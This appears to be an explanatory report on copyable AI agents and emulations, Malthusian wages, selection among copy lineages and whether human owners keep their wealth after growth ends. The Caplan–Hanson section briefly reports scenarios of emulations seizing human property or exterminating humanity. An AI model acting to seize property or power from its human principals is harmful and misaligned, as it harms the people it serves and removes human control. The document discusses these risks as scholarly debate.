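# Copyable AI Agents and the Human Share After Economic Growth Stops

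## How copying, subsistence and shares fit together

Economists and philosophers who write about software workers disagree about whether the human share of wealth would stop shrinking if total wealth eventually stopped growing. Many expect the share to shrink while the economy grows, because people multiply slowly and software can be copied as fast as someone buys computers to run it. During growth this need not hurt anyone, since a smaller share of a much larger total can still be more than people had before. Once growth ends, any further decline in the human share leaves people with less wealth than they had.

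### Digital agents and their copies

A digital agent is a software mind that can work and that its holder can copy exactly whenever hardware is available. An emulation is a digital agent made by modelling a particular human brain; older texts call it an "upload" or an "em". Much of the early theory concerns emulations because writers such as Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, thought copying a brain might be easier than programming a mind from scratch. Human emulation is still a research aim. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) divides the work into recording brain activity, mapping brain structure and building a running model, and focuses on five commonly studied organisms.

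The first copyable workers are trained AI systems. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Li and Bye (2026) calculate that the hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. These agents cannot yet replace a person at every task, but the theory mostly assumes they can.

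A human worker takes about two decades to raise and train. A copy of a digital agent starts with everything the original had learned, so it can begin work as soon as a machine is free. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that builders will supply machines as long as a machine's output covers the cost of making it. They conclude that population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of one human lifetime.

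The limits on copying are therefore limits on hardware, energy, funds and legal permission. The scarcest part of the hardware at present is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Slow construction can also delay the use of chips that have already been made. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a data centre that draws a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the AI developer Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. If governments taxed or banned copying, the law could limit it more than hardware, energy or funds do.

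### How copying pushes wages down

The subsistence cost is the least income that keeps one agent running and able to work. For a digital agent, it covers hardware, electricity, cooling and space. Suppose an agent costs $1 a day to run and can earn $4.

1. The gap of $3 is profit for whoever pays for a copy, whether that is the agent itself, its owner or a lender. Someone makes the copy.
2. The new copy looks for the same kind of work. It has to share land, energy and equipment with the workers already there, so it adds a little less to output than the last one did, and the wage slips.
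3. At $3 another copy still pays, and at $1.10 it still pays. At $1 it does not, and copying stops.

The result is a Malthusian equilibrium, the state in which population has grown until the typical worker earns only the subsistence cost. The name comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that the human population would always tend to grow to the limit of the food supply.

Economic historians have a formula for this process in farming societies, and it carries over. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, write the wage in its simplest form as

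W = (1 − α) × A × (Z / L)^α

where W is the wage, A is productivity, Z is the fixed quantity of land and L is the number of workers. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how heavily production depends on land. For an economy of digital agents, Z can stand for the energy, sites and materials that nobody can make more of. If α is one half, the wage falls from $4 to $1 when the number of workers has risen sixteenfold. Now let a new technology double A. The wage doubles to $2, copying resumes, and it stops again at $1 with four times as many workers, none of them better paid.

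If builders can expand Z as fast as copies multiply, the ratio Z / L stays constant and so does the wage. This is why Shulman and Bostrom tie the fall in wages to natural resources becoming a limiting factor. The argument also depends on enough agents or owners accepting copying at low wages, and on their not having agreed to limit the number of copies.

The subsistence cost is not fixed either. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has been falling about 13-fold a year. With α at one half, each halving of the running cost eventually allows four times as many agents. But the definition requires an agent to be "able to work", and an agent that runs cheaply on last year's software may find no buyer for its labour. Shulman and Bostrom expect wages to fall below what obsolete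 digital minds need to survive.

The same wages might not keep a human alive either. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a case where the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to 1. If the real ratio were anywhere near that, people who live on wages alone would struggle to survive long before the digital population stopped growing.

### Why human wages escaped

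Before industrialization, human societies behaved roughly as Malthus described. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries and found that more productive land and better technology had produced denser populations but not significantly richer ones. In England, plague halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels.

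After that the pattern broke, because output began to grow faster than population could. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity did not grow at all before 1600, then rose by about 2% a decade until 1800 and by 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. Land also mattered less after 1760, as steam power made energy production less dependent on it, so each additional worker lowered wages less than before. Prosperity had only a weak effect on births, as a doubling of real incomes raised population growth by just 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. Later, birth rates fell as societies grew richer, which demographers call the demographic transition. Over the past two centuries, faster output growth and falling birth rates have together let incomes rise far above subsistence in much of the world.

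In *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, a historian of Rome accepts Malthus's logic but disputes his premises, even for the earlier period. Farming populations grew so slowly that a plague, an invasion or a new technique usually arrived before they reached their ceiling, which makes the Malthusian long run "so long that it almost doesn't matter". The essay adds that two societies with the same grain per head can have very different living standards if only one has aqueducts, tiled roofs and good pottery. Malthus also wrote at the start of the demographic transition, when death rates had fallen but birth rates had not, and he mistook an unusual burst of population growth for a permanent rule. Estimates by Bouscasse and colleagues support the point about slow population growth. In England before industrialization, half of a plague's effect on population remained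 after more than 100 years, so wages could stay well above subsistence for generations.

The comfort of slow population growth does not carry over to digital agents. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, and if the number of agents kept that pace, the sixteenfold rise discussed earlier would take about three years. On the English figures, an income four times subsistence adds at most 12 percentage points a decade to human population growth. At that rate the same rise would take about 245 years, and longer in practice, since growth slows as wages fall. According to a review on Econlib, an economics website, the Malthusian model has failed for biological humans for centuries but becomes applicable once minds can multiply like software.

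The point about living standards is more convincing. Virtual surroundings may cost so little that digital agents could live pleasantly on a subsistence income, at least as far as their work allows. The demographic transition is harder to apply to digital agents. It happened because people who could afford more children chose to have fewer. A digital population would need similar restraint, and that restraint would have to survive competition from agents without it.

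### When growth stops

Saturation is the point after which total usable resources no longer grow, or grow too slowly to matter. Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate in *Waste Heat and Habitability* that if energy use on an Earth-like planet grows by about 1% a year, waste heat makes the planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. Expansion into space only postpones saturation. Because nothing travels faster than light, the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually exceeds cubic growth.

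An economy can reach the Malthusian equilibrium without reaching saturation, and vice versa. Copying could push wages down to subsistence within a few years while the economy was still growing quickly. A world that restricted copying could reach its physical limits with high wages and a modest population.

### Three shares

"The human share" can mean at least three quantities. The population share is a group's fraction of all agents. The wealth share is its fraction of all assets by market value. The share of influence is its fraction of decision-making power, which is harder to measure and depends on institutions.

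Suppose 100 humans live among 1,000 digital workers and own half of all assets. If each human and digital worker has one vote, the humans have 9.1% of the votes. If votes are proportional to shareholdings, as in a company, they have half. If the law lets only biological people vote, they have all the votes for as long as the digital workers respect the law.

AI agents are hard to count. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated in 2025 the number of workers that OpenAI's hardware could run. Dividing the daily output of text by the speed of human thought gave about 80 million. Dividing it by the amount of text the software needed to do a human day's work on programming tasks gave 2.4 to 24 million. Dividing the computing power by that of a human brain gave about 100,000. A group's share of the population can therefore change by orders of magnitude with the counting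 method, without any change in its share of wealth.

To see what copying does in different circumstances, suppose the humans in the example own 1,000 of the 2,000 units of total assets at the start, and the digital workers then multiply tenfold.

| Situation | Total assets | Human population share | Human wealth share | Assets per human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,000 | 9.1% | 50% | 10 |
| Tenfold copying, ownership unchanged | 2,000 | 1.0% | 50% | 10 |
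| Tenfold copying, total grows tenfold, human wealth share falls | 20,000 | 1.0% | 20% | 40 |
| Tenfold copying after saturation, human wealth share falls | 2,000 | 1.0% | 20% | 4 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. While total wealth is growing, people can lose more than half of their share and still end up four times as rich, but after saturation the same loss leaves them with less than half of what they had. Their share of the population can collapse without reducing their wealth, as long as ownership doesn't change.

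The answer to the opening question depends on which share is meant. The human share of population can keep falling after saturation, because more efficient software lets the same energy and materials support more agents. The human share of wealth falls only if assets change hands or their market values change, and the main economic dispute is whether copying causes either. The human share of influence could depend on population, wealth, or laws tied to neither.

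A falling share is also different from a falling standard of living, and sources differ sharply on what would happen to living standards. *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading guide to a book by Bostrom, quotes his description of people in a Malthusian future as "idle rentiers" who scrape by on savings or state subsidies, surrounded by advanced technology that they cannot afford. The guide responds that biological humans would do quite well if they held some capital, kept most of it safe from theft and manipulation, and did not multiply too fast. This response does not cover people who own no capital, who would have to live on their wages or whatever others chose to give them.

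## The view that copying lineages displace everyone else

People who own capital are safer than people who don't, but after saturation their safety depends on keeping their share of it. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 1994 that people who never copy themselves would gradually lose their share, even if no one stole from them. He expected wealth to collect in copy lineages, each consisting of all the copies descended from one digital agent and everything they own. Hanson's essay is about emulations and starts with one person deciding whether to accept a copy.

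### The lawyer who accepts a copy

The person is a contract lawyer who is already an emulation and doesn't care either way whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start with only her skills. She agrees if she believes the copy would find its life worth living. Since the copy can earn a contract lawyer's wage, her decision depends only on whether that wage is above some minimum income.

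The copy can start in debt. Suppose a machine costs $600 and the lawyer is willing to live on $2 a day. At a wage of $4 a day, the copy can repay $2 a day and clear the debt in 300 days, ignoring interest. At $2.50 it needs 1,200 days, so the lender still recovers the loan if the machine lasts longer than that. Copying therefore doesn't require the lawyer's savings or anyone's generosity, and it continues until the wage is so close to her minimum that no lender can recover the price of a machine.

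Other lawyers may find the idea repellent and refuse, but this makes little difference because a few willing lawyers can supply as many copies as the market will take. Hanson concludes that the wage falls to near the lowest that any one capable lawyer will accept. The number of working lawyers rises, but many of the original ones lose their jobs, and copies of one woman make up a large fraction of the profession. Workers in professions where no emulation has trained are safe only temporarily, since lenders will finance that training too if the wage covers its cost.

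Hanson qualifies this in two ways, besides assuming that no pact keeps wages up. Many copies of one mind may do badly in jobs that reward originality, and early emulations without good bodies would threaten programmers' jobs sooner than janitors'.

Wages fall for the same reason as in a farming economy. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies this reasoning to AI, with equipment in place of land. Adding equipment raises wages again, but each addition raises them less than the last.

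### From low wages to new values

At this point in the argument, the wage has fallen only to what willing people accept. That may be well above the subsistence cost, because few people today who would make productive emulations would agree to live at subsistence. Hanson says copying would stop at that wage if values stayed as they are, but he doesn't think they would.

Suppose 1,000 emulations do a job equally well. Of these, 990 refuse to be copied for less than $3 a day, nine would accept $2, and one would accept $1.20. Once the wage drops below $3, only ten are still making copies, and below $2 only one is. Without anyone changing their mind, almost everyone in the trade soon shares that one emulation's attitude to work and hardship.

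Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable candidates with extreme and pliable values, because they are the most likely to repay. Copying also transmits values far more reliably than raising children does, because a copy starts with all of the original's convictions, while a child can reject its parents' beliefs. In this report, as in biology, selection means a change in a population's make-up because some heritable types leave more copies than others. Hanson claims that copying makes selection on values fast enough to matter again, after centuries in which human circumstances changed too quickly for selection to keep up.

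Copies cost money, so Hanson expects the lineages that spread over many rounds of copying to be those whose values bring the highest long-run return on all their spending, whether on new copies, skills or rest. He doesn't expect them to be the ones that accept the lowest wage or make the most copies. Rest survives if it makes a worker more productive, but "frills" that don't earn back their cost disappear.

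That is why he thinks both shy and reckless copiers lose. Suppose three lineages start with equal wealth. One makes a copy whenever the copy will earn more than it costs, and grows its wealth by 5% a year. A shy lineage passes up many profitable copies and grows by 3%. A reckless one likes having lots of copies, so it makes many that never repay their cost and grows by 1%. After 100 years, the first lineage holds about 86% of their combined wealth, the shy one about 12.5% and the reckless one less than 2%. The reckless lineage may have had the most members in the early decades, but it has to support the unprofitable ones from its own funds. As it falls behind, it can afford fewer unprofitable members than its rivals can.

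The growth rates in this example are invented. The case against shy copiers is also the weaker half of the argument, because a lineage that dislikes copying could lend its money to lineages that don't and collect much of the same return. Hanson advises people to own shares in firms that lend to emulations, and he thinks non-copiers could grow richer that way while the economy expands. Even so, a shy lender's share still shrinks if it spends part of its income on pleasure while its borrowers reinvest all of theirs.

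Hanson applies the same reasoning to human families. He writes that people who don't want to become highly copied emulations should get used to their descendants being rich but marginalized, "a declining fraction of total wealth and population". The decline in population share follows almost directly from fast copying. The decline in wealth share also requires that non-copiers keep saving less, or earning less on their savings, than the lineages around them.

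### Patience, risk and death

In *Evolved Preferences* (1997), three years after the essay, Hanson asked in more detail which values would win. He relied partly on a 1992 paper by Lawrence Blume and David Easley about the kinds of investor that survive under asexual reproduction. The survivors are as patient as possible, hold the most accurate beliefs available, and have logarithmic utility, meaning each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them.

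Logarithmic utility makes an investor careful with gambles that could hit the whole fortune at once. Suppose a bet multiplies the stake by 2.5 or by 0.3 with equal chances, for an average gain of 40%. A lineage that stakes everything each time will still shrink, because one win and one loss together leave it with 75% of what it had. If it stakes half each time, a win and a loss leave it with almost 114%.

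The calculation changes when each copy takes a separate gamble, because the winners can make up for the losers. A lineage can then profit from ventures in which most copies run out of money and lose their hardware. Hanson therefore expected copies to become casual about their own endings. Many would treat the end of a copy as a gap in memory, like a party they were too drunk to remember.

Copy lineages would be more patient than humans for a simpler reason. A human child carries half of each parent's genes, and Hanson reports an estimate that in a stable population sexual reproduction leads people to value things half as much with each generation of delay. If generations last 25 to 30 years, that is a discount of 2 to 3% a year. A copy inherits everything from its original, so the reason for this discount disappears. People who keep ordinary human impatience would spend sooner and save less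 than an established copy lineage. This is the best reason in Hanson's work to expect a gap in saving to last.

### Which preferences survive

The 1994 essay takes its general theory from *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart 1990). (Ingemar Hansson, with a double s, is a different economist.) Economists normally take people's preferences as given and use them to predict what people will do. Hansson and Stuart instead asked which preferences would survive natural selection in the long run.

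The model describes a "golden age", the growth theorists' term for an economy on a steady path, along which income per head stays constant. Population size is a result of the model, not an assumption. People's preferences determine how much they work, save and consume, and those choices, together with the environment, determine how many descendants they leave. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that give the highest biological fitness resources allow, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain.

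The fittest preferences are also the ones that sustain the largest population. Suppose a valley is full, and at the present level of crowding, families of type A leave exactly one surviving heir per parent while families of type B leave 0.98. The total population barely changes, yet after 100 generations the B families have fallen to 13% of their original number. Then a type C arrives that can leave more than one heir per parent under the same crowding. Its numbers rise, the valley gets more crowded, and the A families begin to fall short of replacement. The process ends only when everyone left is of the type that can still replace itself at the highest level of crowding.

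Hansson and Stuart also found that the surviving agents follow the "golden rule" of growth theory. They behave as if they wanted to maximise total well-being per head across all generations, weighting each equally. A family that consumes too much leaves its heirs short of capital, while one that saves too much goes without things that would have helped it raise more heirs. Hanson's shy and reckless copiers fail similarly, by missing the best balance in opposite directions.

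A population at its maximum size need not be destitute. Collins explains in *Natural selection and saving* that a harsh environment in the model can favour people who like to work and save, and can lead to a sparse population with a lot of capital per head. Hanson likewise says that emulations would not become as poor as possible.

The theory holds only if children inherit preferences, the environment stays much the same for many generations, and there is no agreement to limit births. Digital agents meet the inheritance condition better than any animal. Their environment may be less stable, however, since each new generation of software can change which traits are advantageous.

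Hanson also concludes more than Hansson and Stuart prove. Their theorem covers how many people of each type there will be, not who will own the valley, and a family of type B could in principle keep its estate while its neighbours multiplied. Hanson links numbers to wealth by observing that money can buy copies directly. Rich human families don't reliably have more children, but a lineage of emulations that wants more members can pay for them, so selection for numbers becomes selection for whatever accumulates wealth. However, this implies only that growing lineages will try to accumulate wealth, which they still have to get from somebody.

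### Bostrom's two scenarios

In his 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would be left of the things people care about if such competition went on long enough. He described present-day humans as in an "evolutionary disequilibrium" because our desires evolved in an environment where they led to surviving children, and today they often don't. Contraception, for example, separates sex from reproduction. A man who cared only about the number of his descendants would donate to as many sperm banks as he could, but hardly any men do.

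Such a disequilibrium lasts only while circumstances change faster than selection can respond. Bostrom (2009) later wrote that if the human social and economic environment were frozen in its present state, "Malthus would eventually be vindicated". His example was the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that averages nine children per woman and has kept growing even though many members leave.

The 2004 paper describes two ways the return to equilibrium could go badly. In one, the "mindless outsourcers" begin as emulations who copy themselves. Advances in brain science then make it possible to split a mind into modules, such as arithmetic or language, and connect modules from different people. Buying time on an excellent arithmetic module is cheaper than maintaining a mediocre one, so competitive minds outsource one function after another. Standardising modules is also profitable because it lets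 them work with more partners. In the end, the economy may have no place for a complete mind. Production would be more sophisticated than anything that exists now, but there might be nobody to experience it.

In the scenario that Bostrom called "all work and no fun", the workers remain whole minds and may be conscious, but they lose most of what makes life worthwhile. Humour, music, games, love and conversation may have helped our ancestors to win mates and allies, partly because a good joke or a graceful dance is hard to fake and so reveals a healthy brain. If employers can inspect a mind directly, they don't need such signals. The types that multiply might then be those that do only intense, repetitive work.

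Bostrom offered these as possibilities, to challenge the assumption that evolution will go on producing things we value because it has done so in the past. He thought that only a "singleton", a single decision-making body at the highest level, could reliably steer the process. The outsourcers make Hanson's picture worse for the human share of wealth in one respect, since standard modules could undercut even the successful lineages of emulations. They also make it less certain, since a module rented by the hour may own nothing, and the wealth would then belong to whoever owns the modules.

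### What The Age of Em changed

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), published more than two decades after his essay, describes the emulation economy at book length and gives numerical estimates where the essay predicted only the direction of change. Once emulations of about 1,000 people compete for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, he expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware they run on. Most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive lineages, which the book calls clans.

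The winners also differ between the two accounts. Hanson's 1994 account has selection favouring the few people willing to work for the least, while in his 2016 account the winners are an elite who resemble Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state. The change follows from the fact that a brilliant worker costs no more to copy than a dull one, so employers have no reason to settle for the dull one. In a passage quoted by Econlib, Hanson infers that wages would become more equal, though not necessarily wealth, and that firms would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than today.

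In this scenario, emulations are routinely relaxed about ending, as Hanson predicted in 1994. "Spurs", copies that are made at the start of a working day and end or retire when it closes, do most of the work. Emulations run at about 1,000 times human speed, the economy doubles every few weeks, and the era lasts only a year or two of calendar time. Humans live comfortably on their investments, at the margins of the emulations' world.

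The book therefore mostly postpones the essay's question about human wealth. Humans start out owning nearly everything, and the era ends before a slow decline in their share would have become obvious. Hanson expects the fraction of world income that goes to wages to rise, but people who live on capital may still receive much of that income. An emulation on a subsistence wage spends most of its pay on hardware, energy and cooling, and the owners of those things may be human.

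### Caplan's objections

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague in economics at George Mason University, reviewed the book on Econlib and disliked most of it. He objected to Hanson calling future humans marginalized. If foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's assets, he wrote, nobody would call them marginalized, even if none of them ever ran a company. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he had taken the word from audiences who were upset that humans would no longer be central. He agreed that humans could "for a while" own most of the new economy. The limit on time matters more than the choice of word, because the 1994 forecast is about what happens afterwards.

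Caplan then argued that if emulations are as human as Hanson makes them, the owners are in danger. Fast emulations live through millennia in one calendar year. If each of their generations has only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, Caplan puts the risk at around 40% a year. That figure requires about 100 generations a year. At the book's typical speed, a calendar year contains 1,000 subjective years, or 40 generations of 25 years, and the risk is about 18%, which is still high. The calculation also assumes that each generation's chance is independent of what came before, although institutions that have kept the peace for a long time may be sturdier than new ones.

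Hanson argues in the book that emulations would rely on the same laws and financial institutions as humans and so would have reason to protect them. When Caplan pressed him, he called this "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and said he could say little about what would follow the era of emulations. After the two debated in public that October, Econlib (2016) reported that Hanson gave a 30% chance that emulations would exterminate humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson commented below the report that he had meant at most 30%.

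Caplan doesn't expect a seizure himself, because he thinks Hanson is wrong about which people would be copied. He expects owners to choose humble workaholics with little personal life and treat them as slaves. On Econlib (2016), he compared them to farm animals bred for docility and concluded that humans who began in control would stay in control. The comparison is useful here because chickens outnumber people but own nothing. Farmers keep the proceeds and decide which chickens reproduce. Hanson's forecast about wealth depends on lineages keeping their own earnings. If someone else owns the copies, their numbers can grow enormously while the returns go to the owner.

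Hanson answered that most people in history have not been slaves, even where competition was fierce, and that threats of pain seem to work only for routine physical labour. Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that this evidence comes from workers who were free to quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists built the bomb quickly even though they were not. He added that slave owners used to punish wastefully because they couldn't tell what a slave was capable of, but that owners could find this out by testing a few dozen identical copies. In *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reported that he had read up on the economics of slavery and still found no reason to expect all emulations to be slaves. He pointed out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people to be scanned would either expect decent treatment or have to be killed against their will.

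That last reply is a good one for emulations, but it doesn't help with trained AI systems, which never lived as humans who could bargain, and whose developers choose their dispositions and own the copies. On ownership, today's digital agents are closer to Caplan's picture than to Hanson's.

They disagreed most sharply about growth. An economy that doubled every month would be nearly 17 million times larger after two years. Caplan thought that zoning, regulation and shortages of natural resources would prevent such growth, and said that even if emulations arrived, one in a million would be generous odds. Hanson pointed out that farming and then industry had each raised the growth rate more than fiftyfold. Caplan may well be right about the pace, but that would not weaken the case for displacement. Additional copies push wages down because land or materials are scarce. The bottlenecks he described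 would also deprive humans of the very high investment returns that were supposed to compensate them, and would bring saturation closer.

### Alexander's objections

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, liked the book but thought it wasn't strange enough. He argued in his *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex that competition would push emulations beyond being hard-working people with hobbies and marriages. If engineers can adjust an emulation's mind, they can give it a permanent, perfectly targeted stimulant so that its attention never leaves the task, and let its boss control its pleasure centres. Alexander saw little difference between the result and the "Ascended Economy", an idea he drew from the writer Nick Land, in which algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run companies and no human is a worker, investor or customer.

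Hanson thought this underrated how useful ordinary human traits are. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, he noted that workers who take breaks get more done, that a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and that love and sex help people form alliances. He expected competitive employers to repair and repurpose such traits before discarding them. He teased Alexander, who wrote many long essays while working full time in medicine, for being the sort of person an emulation economy would copy unaltered.

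A reader replied below the post that the process needs only one small success. If someone finds a modification that lets a mind do the same work with 10% less computing, copies of that mind can take over an industry, and researchers have a reason to keep looking because they could earn licence fees. This seems right over long periods. Hanson's examples show that some leisure and affection help the minds we have now produce enough to justify the resources they use, but not that no substitute could do the same with fewer resources. He also said he was offering no long-term assurances.

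Alexander also predicted that AI built from scratch would arrive before emulations, as engines arrived before artificial muscles, and he was right about the order. Hanson had allowed for this in 1994, when he wrote that many of his conclusions might no longer apply once human-level AI was available at a competitive cost. The loans and the falling wages carry over to trained AI with little change, but the evolution of values carries over less well. Hanson imagined selection among people who already had various desires and their own property. A trained system gets its dispositions from a developer, and the number of copies depends on what customers will pay for. Selection can still operate, but it favours whatever developers and customers reward, which need not be a wish to accumulate wealth.

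Alexander was fairly optimistic about the fate of humans. He thought ordinary people could survive "at least for a while" in enclaves, living on the proceeds of their investments while the machine economy went on around them.

### Which steps need growth

Part of Hanson's argument describes a population boom, which can't continue after saturation. Once the wage has reached the subsistence cost and every site and power supply is in use, an additional copy earns no surplus to repay a loan. Lenders would still finance replacements for worn-out machines, or a better type of worker to take over from a worse one.

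Wages fall when there are more workers for each unit of other inputs, even if total resources aren't growing. Growth in those other inputs delays the fall. Hanson argues that growth also protects biological humans, because wealth per head must rise as long as the economy expands faster than people can have babies. He expected this to last until artificial wombs arrived, or until raw materials or new knowledge began to run out. His book argues that growth must end over cosmic time. Without a government able to regulate reproduction everywhere, he expects selection to then make behaviour extremely well adapted and living standards to settle near subsistence.

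Selection on shares doesn't require growth either, as a short formula makes clear. Let s be a group's share of total wealth, g the growth rate of its own wealth and G the growth rate of the total. Then

rate of change of s = s × (g − G)

How the shares of wealth change depends only on the difference between the two growth rates. If two groups each own half of everything and one group's wealth grows one percentage point a year faster, the slower group's share falls to 27% after 100 years and less than 1% after 500. This is practically the same whether the whole economy grows by 10% a year or not at all. Overall growth affects only whether the slower group also becomes poorer in absolute terms.

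The formula doesn't establish whether a difference of one percentage point would last. During the boom, such a difference can arise because some lineages take profitable opportunities that others decline. After saturation, those opportunities are gone. A lineage can still gain on others by running its copies more cheaply or spending less of what it earns, but it can add to its property only when somebody else sells. A human family that lived on the income from its land and never sold any would still own all of it, however many copies its tenants had made.

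## The view that human owners keep their wealth while outnumbered

On this view, people who don't copy themselves become a small, rich minority living on rent, dividends and royalties, while nearly all the workers around them are digital. They gain in the same way that landowners who never sell usually do well when tenants multiply. In a passage of *The Age of Em* quoted in an Econlib review, Hanson lists the property humans would start with, such as real estate, stocks, bonds and patents, and compares future humans to today's retirees, who keep their property although they no longer work. Caplan thought such owners would be "ultimately in charge" and compared them to shareholders. In a comment below the review, Hanson pointed out that shareholders have little control over public companies.

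### Ricardo's landlords

The economist David Ricardo explained rent in 1817 by comparing fields of different quality. Suppose a worker can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on the best field in a valley, and 80, 60 and 40 on the next three. The first worker to arrive takes the best field and keeps all 100 sacks. The second takes the 80-sack field. The owner of the best field can now charge 20 sacks in rent, because a tenant who pays 20 and keeps 80 does as well as someone who farms the second field rent-free. Each new worker has to farm poorer land, and the yield of the poorest field in use sets everyone's wage.

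| Workers | Wage (sacks) | Total output | Total rent | Rent as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 80 | 180 | 20 | 11% |
| 3 | 60 | 240 | 60 | 25% |
| 4 | 40 | 280 | 120 | 43% |

The landlords have done nothing except own fields that nobody can copy. Their income rises because their tenants compete with one another.

The wage formula for farming societies leads to a similar result. If wages follow that formula, the rent on each unit of land is

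R = α × A × (L / Z)^(1 − α)

with the same symbols as before. When α is one half, the sixteenfold rise in workers that cuts the wage from $4 to $1 also makes the rent four times as high. Total output grows fourfold too, so landowners still receive half of it, but the half is now much larger.

Once wages reach the subsistence cost and copying stops, rent stops rising, but it doesn't fall. Owners can therefore stay rich after saturation if they still own the land.

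### What would stay scarce

In a digital economy, software, skills and designs are as easy to copy as the workers. Factories can make more chips, so chips earn unusually high returns only until supply catches up with demand. In the long run, energy, minerals, good sites and the capacity to get rid of waste heat would be scarce in the way land is. The law can also create scarcity. A patent or an exclusive licence to run a particular model earns money because others are not allowed to make cheap copies, and it stops earning money when governments stop enforcing it.

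Even a fixed asset doesn't always gain from automation. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with three goods: one that machines make ever more cheaply, one in fixed supply, and a general resource that people can either consume or use to make the automated good. If everyone values the fixed good and the general resource in the same proportions, total rent on the fixed good is

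total rent = (β / γ) × (M − qX)

where M is the stock of the general resource, q is the cost of one automated unit, X is the number of units people buy, and β and γ measure how strongly people want the fixed good and the general resource. Suppose M is 100, β equals γ, and people buy 40 automated units at a cost of 1 each, so that rent is 60. Then the cost halves. If people now buy 60 units, they spend only 30 on them and rent rises to 70. If they buy 100 units, they spend 50 and rent falls to 50. Cheaper automation enriches landlords only when people spend less on automated goods in total. Digital agents might spend more on computing as it gets cheaper, which in this model would hurt landlords. However, the model leaves out the land and power that the extra computers would need, and that demand would push rents back up.

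Song also distinguishes two kinds of scarce computing. In one simulation, the number of computers is fixed but each becomes more productive, while demand for their output stays the same. Rent on the computers falls from 64 units to almost nothing. In the other, a hard limit on output keeps computing scarce, and rent rises from 446 to 607. A population that makes another copy whenever doing so is profitable is closer to the second case, because it would use any spare capacity.

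Song also finds that a group's share of the use of the fixed good is a weighted average of its share of ownership and its share of all other purchasing power. Suppose humans own half the land, have 1% of other purchasing power, and the weights are equal. They can use 25.5% of the land themselves and rent out the rest of what they own. The number of tenants doesn't appear in the formula, so the result applies even when the owners are outnumbered. But the model describes a single moment and takes ownership as given, so it can't show whether humans would still own half the land a thousand years later.

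Eden and Kuruc, in *The long run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, estimate that natural resources receive less than 5% of global income, and find no trend in that share over half a century in which the world's population doubled. They expect the share to stay small, partly because they don't expect future populations to be far outside historical experience. That reason would no longer hold if AI agents could be copied quickly. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, agrees that the share may stay low for a long time, but presumes it would reach 100% as technology matured and solar panels and robot factories filled the world.

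If that is right, most of today's wealth is in the wrong form for the end of growth. Someone who owns factories and software early in the boom would have to trade them for energy and sites before everyone else wanted to do the same. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) uses the feudal aristocracy as a warning. Aristocrats' capital was land, and when industry changed what counted as capital, they "entirely failed to maintain their relative power". Many stayed rich for generations, but other people owned the new factories. Human owners could lose ground in the same way at each change of technology before saturation.

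### Owners' incomes in recent models

Models from 2025 and 2026 differ on how much labour income would remain after automation. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) takes the simplest case, in which machines can do every human task. In its model, human labour then drops out of production, wages fall to zero, and the owners of capital and AI receive the entire surplus. It also predicts that demand will collapse because workers can no longer buy anything. This prediction is less convincing, since the owners can spend or invest the money themselves.

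A single task that machines cannot do would change the result. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that output depends on both mental and physical work, and that at least one essential physical task always needs a human. Under competition, workers' share of income settles at the weight of physical work in production. If that weight were 30%, people would keep earning 30% of all income no matter how far the price of mental work fell. The assumption that one task will always need a human is hard to defend for the distant future, because digital agents would have a strong incentive to design a robot that could do it.

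The approach to full automation could also be gradual. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income falls as fewer tasks require a person, but tools that make the remaining workers more productive support it. Whether labour income collapses near full automation depends on which effect is stronger. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gives figures for an earlier stage, when workers receive 53% of output. At that stage, a 10% expansion of AI raises the real wage but reduces labour's share of income by about 1%. Wages would fall only if AI were a much closer substitute for workers, with an elasticity of substitution above about 3. An elasticity of 3 means that when the relative cost of workers rises by 1%, firms use 3% fewer workers for each unit of AI. A copy that could do everything a human worker can do, at lower cost, would have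 an elasticity well above that.

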